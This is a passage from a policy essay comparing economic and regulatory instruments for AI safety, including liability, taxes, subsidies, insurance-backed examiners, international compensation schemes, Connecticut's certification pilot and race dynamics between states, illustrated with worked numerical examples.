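| Minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots | Total spending rises if the standard is above the current level | Agencies may stop using AI |
| Larger fines for accidents | Total spending rises | Lower profits may slow the spread of AI |
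| Subsidy for safety training | Total spending rises if it goes to the right company | Taxpayers or the industry must pay for it |

A moderate audit of the supplier may not make the chatbots any safer, because the agencies can cut their own training in response. It still saves money, since the supplier does once what each agency would otherwise do separately. A subsidy should go to the agencies if they still add training of their own, and to the supplier if the agencies have stopped. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes only the supplier's fees, which rise to cover it.

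Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risk. The agencies invest in safety because accidents cost them money, so they would have much less reason to prevent a disaster that mainly hurt non-customers.

### When activity moves abroad

A company may avoid a national charge by moving the taxed activity to another country. Climate policy provides the longest record of this. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) explains that Europe's carbon market gives companies a reason to move polluting stages of production to countries with weaker rules, a shift economists call carbon leakage.

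Companies seem to have moved less than this reasoning suggests. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) cites a study by Naegele and Zaklan that found no evidence of leakage from European manufacturing. Another study it cites found no significant leakage either, but did not test whether companies were making new investments elsewhere. The carbon market also put little pressure on companies to move, since many permits were free and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. A high charge on AI could have a larger effect, because a developer can rent computing power in another country without moving its engineers.

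The European Commission proposed a border charge in 2021 to deal with leakage. Importers of certain goods would pay roughly the carbon price that European producers pay, while the EU gradually stopped giving permits away. A government can do something similar for AI by applying its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that moved abroad would escape the rules only by giving up its customers in that market. But the rules would not cover a developer that sells nothing there, and border checks can't stop people from downloading model weights.

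Enforcement also varies between countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies nine dedicated AI regulators and finds that five of them, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have no enforcement powers.

### Governments that fear falling behind

Governments may also keep penalties low on purpose. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that countries can have a reason to regulate too little so that they outcompete their rivals. Two governments can then face the same choice as the two developers in the payoff table, but no higher authority can fine them.

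A government has less reason to race if the losing country would still get much of the benefit. Suppose racing against a country that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but adds a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. If the loser gets nothing, racing is worth 68% of the prize on average (0.85 × 0.8) and pausing is worth 50%. If the loser gets 60% of what the winner gets, racing is worth about 78% and pausing 80%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Governments that expect the winner to dominate will find this argument less convincing.

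Two governments that both prefer a pause still have to trust each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that both countries benefit if they pause together, but a country that pauses alone is left exposed. Their agreement holds only while each has enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes. They have less time when they are close in capability.

### Victims in another country

Even a government that makes its developers liable at home may leave foreign victims without compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but the dispute raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws would apply. Tran also considers a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. Patients who receive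 harmful advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

When foreigners can't easily sue a developer for harm, it also has less reason to take precautions that would protect people in its own country. If the developer in the $10 million example had to compensate everyone it harmed, the safety measure would save it $18 million in expected damages and $2 million in its own losses. If 60% of the harm to others fell on foreigners who couldn't sue, the total saving would be only $9.2 million, so the developer would leave the measure out.

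Nuclear treaties show how countries could share responsibility. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, victims claim from the reactor's operator without having to prove fault, normally in the country where the accident happened. Private insurance pays at least the first €700 million, the national government at least the next €500 million, and the member countries together another €300 million. That €1.5 billion is less than 3% of the roughly $60 billion that Japan expects to pay for Fukushima.

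The treaties also left gaps. The Vienna Convention of 1963 let countries set their own liability limits. Until the late 1980s it operated separately from the Paris Convention, so victims in a country belonging to one had no automatic right to compensation for an accident in a country belonging to the other. Countries with little or no nuclear industry questioned why they should help pay for riskier reactors elsewhere.

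During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran suggests that AI will probably need a mix of strict liability, shared compensation funds and international risk-sharing, but does not propose a specific institution.

The hardest choice is who should pay. A nuclear plant has an obvious operator, but an AI accident may involve a large developer, several suppliers and a start-up that couldn't cover the damage. Public money is also harder to justify for a commercial chatbot than for a vaccination campaign, because taxpayers would bear losses while companies kept the profits. A fund paid for by developers would avoid that problem, but it would make them more careful only if riskier developers paid more, as riskier tank owners in Michigan did after private insurance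 replaced their shared fund.

### Subsidies between rival states

Subsidies avoid several of the problems with penalties. Companies have no reason to move abroad to escape them, foreign courts do not have to enforce them, and a government can offer them without putting its own developers at a financial disadvantage. Subsidies may therefore seem better suited than penalties to competition between countries.

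But a subsidy for caution gives the company, not its government, a reason to slow down. Suppose developers A and B in the payoff table are in different countries, and A's government pays A $350 million to be careful. A is now careful whatever B does, but B still hurries and wins nine times out of ten. A's government has spent the money and probably lost the race, so it has little more reason to offer the subsidy than to impose an equally effective penalty.

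The case for subsidies is stronger for precautions that cost money but take little time, such as guarding model weights, and for safety research that every developer can use. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, though developers may still race. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, but this cancels only 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. A tax credit could pay for safety research if officials could distinguish it from work on capability.

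Subsidies for computing power are more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues model developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. Cheaper computing lets developers do more of both, but disaster still becomes more likely if the difficulty of protecting systems rises fast enough as their performance improves. For example, suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and doubling performance without more safety work cuts the odds of avoiding disaster to a quarter of what they were. If a developer doubles the computing power it spends on each, the chance of disaster rises from 10% to nearly 14%.

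A very large subsidy to one developer can instead increase safety, because if its rivals can no longer compete, it can spend heavily on safety and still win. But if a rival state matches the subsidy, computing becomes cheaper for both sides, which lowers safety under the same assumptions. Choosing a more careful company doesn't reliably solve this, since Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

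A government acting alone therefore has the best case for subsidising safety research that it is willing to share with rivals. It can also fund better ways to detect secret AI development, which both countries could use to check each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheaper monitoring can help an agreement last.

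## Combining money, rules and persuasion

Monitoring also matters within a country, because every instrument except persuasion requires an authority to find something out. An inspector has to know whether a developer installed a safety measure, a tax office has to measure what it taxes, and a court has to trace harm to its source. The table compares eight instruments on this requirement and four other points.

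| Instrument | What the authority must know | When money moves | If harm exceeds the company's assets | Public cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral persuasion | Very little | Never directly | Can still work if managers care about outsiders | Very low | Very easy, since nobody can enforce a pledge |
| Direct regulation | Which precautions are worth their cost, and whether companies take them | When companies comply | Works if inspectors act before the accident | Inspectors and technical staff | Hard if inspectors can check, easy if not |
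| Taxes | How much harm each unit does, and how many units there are | As the activity takes place | Works if the company pays in advance | Negative, since taxes raise money | Easy if the tax base is only loosely linked to the harm |
| Tradable permits | The right total, and how much each company uses | When companies buy permits | A cap limits the total, but one buyer can concentrate the danger | Low, or negative with auctions | Much the same as for taxes |
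| Liability | Little in advance, but courts must establish cause and often fault | After harm | Poor, since a company can't lose more than it has | Courts | Easy if victims can't trace the harm |
| Insurance | How much cover to require, and whether insurers can pay | Premiums before harm, claims after | Better, but only up to the policy limit | Low unless the government shares losses | Easy if insurers can't observe the risk |
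| Fines | Whether a company broke a rule, and what it gained | After a proven breach | Works for breaches found before the accident | Investigators, partly offset by the fines | Easy if only insiders know of the breach |
| Subsidies | What the work costs, and whether it would have happened anyway | During the work or after it succeeds | Works, since the company receives money | High | Easy if companies can relabel ordinary work |

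### Disputed entries

A tax can work even when a disaster would cost more than a company owns, because the company pays for the risk in advance. In an earlier example, a company with $100 billion in assets would not spend $500 million to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the government charged $1 billion for each 0.1 point of risk, the company would save money by making the cut, and it could afford the charge. A start-up with an equally dangerous model couldn't, so the charge would amount to a ban if the government could prevent companies from releasing models without paying. Critics doubt that officials can estimate such risks well enough to set the charge.

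Liability seems to require the least from officials, which is much of its appeal to Weil. But judges and juries must then decide the hard questions, such as how careful the developer was or, under Weil's plan for punitive damages, how likely a disaster was.

People disagree about how much incentives cost the public, because some of the cost never appears in a budget. The cap on nuclear operators' liability costs the government nothing in a normal year, even though economists count it as a subsidy. Free permits also have a hidden cost, since the government could have auctioned them.

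Arbel would probably object to the entry on how easily companies evade persuasion. Arbel thinks companies can game tax credits but cannot consistently fake the technical work needed to top a public safety ranking. However, scores on many safety tests rise with general ability, so a developer could climb the ranking just by making its model more capable.

### Why one instrument may not be enough

A technology can cause two problems at once, such as harm to outsiders and too little research into preventing that harm. In a 2012 article on climate policy, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous argued for treating these problems separately. In earlier models, which took technical progress as given, the only recommended policy was a carbon tax that rose over time, according to the review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022).

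In the 2012 model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. They start with the dirty kind because it is more advanced, and each improvement makes the next one more profitable. A carbon tax makes clean research more attractive, but a government that uses only the tax has to set it higher than the harm from pollution would justify, which reduces output. If it also subsidises clean research, it can keep the tax lower. When clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology, the subsidy can eventually end because scientists will choose clean research without it. Delay raises the economic cost of switching because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing.

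A similar solution would work for the earlier example of a $100 million safety technique that rivals can copy. The technique would save each developer $30 million in damages, so if a subsidy covered just over $70 million, one developer would pay the remaining cost, and damages could stay equal to the harm. The subsidy would have to require the developer to share the technique.

The comparison with climate policy is imperfect because officials can tell a wind turbine from a coal boiler more easily than they can tell AI safety research from capabilities research. A subsidy meant for safety could therefore fund capabilities research instead, and widen the gap between the two that the policy was supposed to close.

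Uncertainty about the law is another reason to combine instruments. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show that negligence liability alone can lead to the wrong amount of care when the law is uncertain, and that a safety standard set in advance can correct this.

Uncertainty about what a court will call careless can lead a developer to spend too little or too much on safety. Suppose a $10 million safety measure cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. An accident would cost other people $1.8 billion, but a developer that installs the measure would owe them nothing. If a court is certain to call leaving it out careless, a developer that does so expects to owe $54 million. If the developer thinks the chance of that ruling is only 10%, it expects to owe $5.4 million. The measure would also reduce the developer's own expected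 losses by $2 million, but the total saving of $7.4 million is less than the measure's cost, so the developer leaves it out. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it would pay up to $29 million for a measure worth $20 million to society.

A rule requiring the measure would fix the first mistake. Kolstad and colleagues find that a standard should be less strict when liability backs it up than when it stands alone. A standard on its own has to cover every worthwhile precaution, while one combined with liability can serve as a minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the original proof needed one more assumption, which they consider mild.

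Injuries that money can't fully compensate may be another reason to combine liability with regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines accidents in which victims can affect their own exposure to danger. If victims might die or suffer serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may add a safety standard.

### What 1,500 climate policies can teach

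The broadest evidence on policy combinations comes from a 2024 study by Annika Stechemesser and colleagues. They examined about 1,500 climate policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022. For each country, they used a statistical method based on machine learning to search for sudden drops in emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport. They counted a drop only if it stood out from emissions in other countries and factors such as economic growth could not explain it. They then checked which policies had begun or become stricter at about the same time.

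The researchers found 63 large reductions in emissions that they could link to policies, totalling 0.6 billion to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most types of policy cut emissions more in combination than alone. Taxes were the main exception and often did about as well alone. The researchers found no case in which a ban on coal power or combustion-engine cars alone produced a large cut. Britain's phase-out of coal power, for example, came with a minimum carbon price for power stations.

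The share of policies that worked may be higher than 4%, because several policies often contributed to one reduction and the method misses gradual effects, such as those of research subsidies. The method may also overstate the effect of combinations, because governments that adopt several policies at once may be more determined to cut emissions in other ways.

The study provides only weak evidence about AI. Countries measure their emissions every year, but nobody has a comparable record of how dangerous AI systems are. Reported incidents are a poor substitute, since a good reporting law would increase the number reported. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't measure whether catastrophes have become rarer. Still, the study gives governments a reason not to assume that a ban will work without a financial incentive, and to judge a policy by its results rather than by how many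 measures it contains.

### Private examiners with public licences

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose combining rules with a market. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

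Under their plan, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but are not supposed to compete on how safe they make companies, because all of them have to meet the government's target to keep their licences.

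In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to attack its models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would grant licences only to testers whose work gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and raise the standard as methods improved. Research groups that now test models as non-profits could then attract investors or larger donations.

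Private regulators could also work across borders. A developer could choose one that several countries had licensed, instead of satisfying a separate regulator in each. The countries would not have to agree on a single technical standard, since each could license only the regulators it trusted.

Governments can write detailed technical tests themselves, as China has done. A Chinese standard for generative AI calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown.

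Hadfield and Clark also admit that their plan needs enough customers to keep several private regulators in business. That is a serious problem for frontier AI, which has few developers. They expect a government to find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies, but with only five developers the plan would give it more organisations to watch. The government would also need its own experts to notice when a private regulator was too lenient. Hadfield and Clark mention two failures of this kind. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing properly before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

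### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will test a voluntary version from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five independent organisations to examine AI models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes the certificate as a trusted seal of approval and says Virginia has ordered a study of the same approach.

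The pilot gives examiners more freedom than Hadfield and Clark's plan. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, which the department can accept or reject. An earlier version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), required the department to sign agreements setting minimum standards for each organisation's examinations. The later act repealed that version and leaves the organisations to set those standards. It also provides no dedicated money for oversight and requires the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

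A certified company can show its certificate to the court if someone sues over an injury or property damage that the examination was meant to prevent. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency, so the certificate wouldn't help in a case like the California attorney general's suit against OpenAI. A company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the examiner or failed to make a correction the examiner required.

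Suppose a developer expects injury claims of $20 million a year, and a certificate would lower its chance of losing them from 50% to 30%. The certificate would save the developer an average of $4 million a year, so it would pay $1 million for the examination needed to get one. The saving may be smaller, because American courts usually let defendants show that they followed recognised safety standards even without a certificate.

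Business groups wanted more legal protection. CBIA complains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot offers no true legal safe harbour and could lead to compulsory examinations later. According to an analysis published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a draft of the bill included a separate safe-harbour programme that would have given businesses using AI some protection under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed approved guidelines.

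The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then the state may know how many companies took part and what the examinations cost, but probably not whether certified models cause fewer serious accidents.

### Who should pay the examiner

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects that an examiner who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis, companies issuing securities could choose the agency that rated them, and agencies competed by giving generous ratings. A government could revoke the licences of lenient examiners, but to do that well it would need the expertise it relies on private examiners to supply.

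Supporters of private certification point to Underwriters Laboratories, the American company whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned down a building. Manufacturers still want honest tests because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. A rogue AI model, however, might attack a company that had never used it.

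Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurer examine them. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a certification company, but it would lose money if they missed a danger. It could also reassess the developer after a major change, such as publishing a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, tasks that Weil says require no judgement about which models are safe.

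This understates what the government would have to know. To choose between a minimum of $1 billion and one of $50 billion, it would have to judge how much harm a model could do. Insurers can also compete by being lenient, as sellers of cyber insurance did when they avoided close inspections for fear of losing customers. Weil accepts that if a catastrophe were too large for insurers to cover, they would have little more at stake than paid examiners. For those risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight.

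A government could also choose the examiner itself. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested this with more than 400 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experiment, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

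The experiment is good evidence that developers should not choose their own examiners, although it changed several things at once. Chimney emissions are also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model, because two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is.

According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed examiners. Weil suggests amending the bill to link those examinations to insurance.

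### Information for lenders, investors and buyers

Companies other than insurers could also lose money if a developer is careless. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, customers and investors could all push developers to reduce risk if they had comparable information about different AI systems.

They describe an investor's choice with a standard formula:

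RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is what the investment is worth to the investor after allowing for risk. E(X) is the average profit the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the profit could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that uncertainty. If the expected profit is $100 million, σ(X) is $50 million and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth $75 million. If a disclosure then reveals weak safeguards that raise σ(X) to $120 million, the value falls to $40 million, even if the expected profit stays the same.

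The formula leaves out harm to other people unless the investor has to pay for it, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, the 2010 oil spill from BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pressing the company to disclose more and improve its safety afterwards. But investors had a strong reason to care because the law had made BP pay. If a developer would never have to pay for the harm, a profit-seeking investor has little reason to avoid the risk, even when it is disclosed.

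Lenders may be more cautious than shareholders, because they can lose the whole loan but don't share in unusually high profits. Suppose an accident would also leave the developer in the $10 million example unable to repay $900 million of loans. The safety measure cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which is worth $9 million to the lenders. If they could verify that the developer had installed it, they could reduce the interest by up to $9 million, enough to close the $8 million gap.

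Lenders would need information they could compare across developers. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, but each company can describe its risks and safeguards in its own way. Every developer could instead fill in a standard form with the same types of test results and incident records. Publishing all the details might help thieves and attackers, so an independent auditor could check the sensitive parts and release only a summary.

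Buyers can also act on such information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the video-calling company Zoom came under scrutiny for its weak security. It hired outside firms to examine its systems and introduced end-to-end encryption. Customers cared because their own calls were at risk, and they would have had less reason to demand protection for strangers.

Tomei and colleagues report that 1,395 investors managing $59 trillion had endorsed United Nations principles for responsible investment. These investors have promised to consider more than financial results, but this does not oblige them to reject a profitable company because it is dangerous.

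### Incentives before mandates

Disclosure can also show regulators which precautions work. Arbel argues that financial incentives can prepare for later rules, because nobody yet knows exactly what AI safety rules should require. A tax credit could pay for better tests, and a certification scheme could start with simple criteria and update them each year. As more developers adopted a precaution, courts could treat it as part of reasonable care, and a regulator could eventually require it.

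Suppose five developers each need the $10 million safety measure. A rule requiring it immediately would cost them $50 million in total. If the government first spent $20 million on research that cut the price to $3 million, the research and the five measures together would cost $35 million. The rule would still be necessary, because each developer would spend $3 million to save only $2 million of its own losses, but it would be cheaper and easier to pass.

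Car safety followed a similar path, though without a subsidy. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained little from promoting them. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, and American law required seat belts in new cars in 1968. By then, regulators could see that the belts were practical. But voluntary adoption can leave many people unprotected for years, as it did here.

Such incentives can limit later choices, so Arbel is too optimistic in writing that they "foreclose nothing". Companies that receive money for a precaution may lobby against a law that would require the precaution without payment. Early support can also lock in a mediocre method, much as American regulators' preference for familiar reactor designs helped light water reactors to dominate nuclear power. A government could reduce both risks by setting an end date for the subsidy and paying for any method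 that achieves the required result.

### When one instrument weakens another

The benefit of combining rules with liability disappears if a company that follows the rules can't be sued. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved private organisation's standards. Weil argues that such protection replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever qualifies for it.

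Suppose the rules require the $10 million measure, and an engineer then thinks of another that would cost $5 million and prevent $40 million of expected harm. A developer liable for all the harm would install it. A developer with immunity would not install it, because it would save only its own tenth of the loss, or $4 million. A legislature that grants immunity therefore needs much stricter rules, because they have to prevent harm without help from liability. Connecticut's certificate weakens the incentive less, since a court can consider it and still hold the company responsible.

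Two instruments can also be too strong when combined. If the developer must pay a charge of $18 million for each percentage point of accident risk and also compensate every victim, cutting the risk by one point saves it $38 million, of which $20 million is expected compensation. It would then be willing to spend up to $38 million on a measure that prevents $20 million of expected harm. The government could avoid this by reducing the charge by the damages it expects courts to award.

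A new rule may not reduce pollution when a cap on permits already fixes the total. In the example of the two power plants, the government issues 4,000 permits, and the first plant can clean more cheaply. If a rule orders the second plant to remove 500 more tons at $500 each, it needs 500 fewer permits. The first plant can keep those permits and remove 500 fewer tons, saving $100 a ton. Total pollution stays the same, but cleaning costs $200,000 more. The government has to cancel 500 permits for the rule to make the air cleaner.

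Small payments can crowd out moral motives, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage honest reporting. A company that expects a victim's lawyer to read its incident reports has a reason to write less in them. In aviation, American law addresses this problem by barring lawsuits for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. A law on AI incidents could protect reports in the same way and still leave developers liable for the harm.
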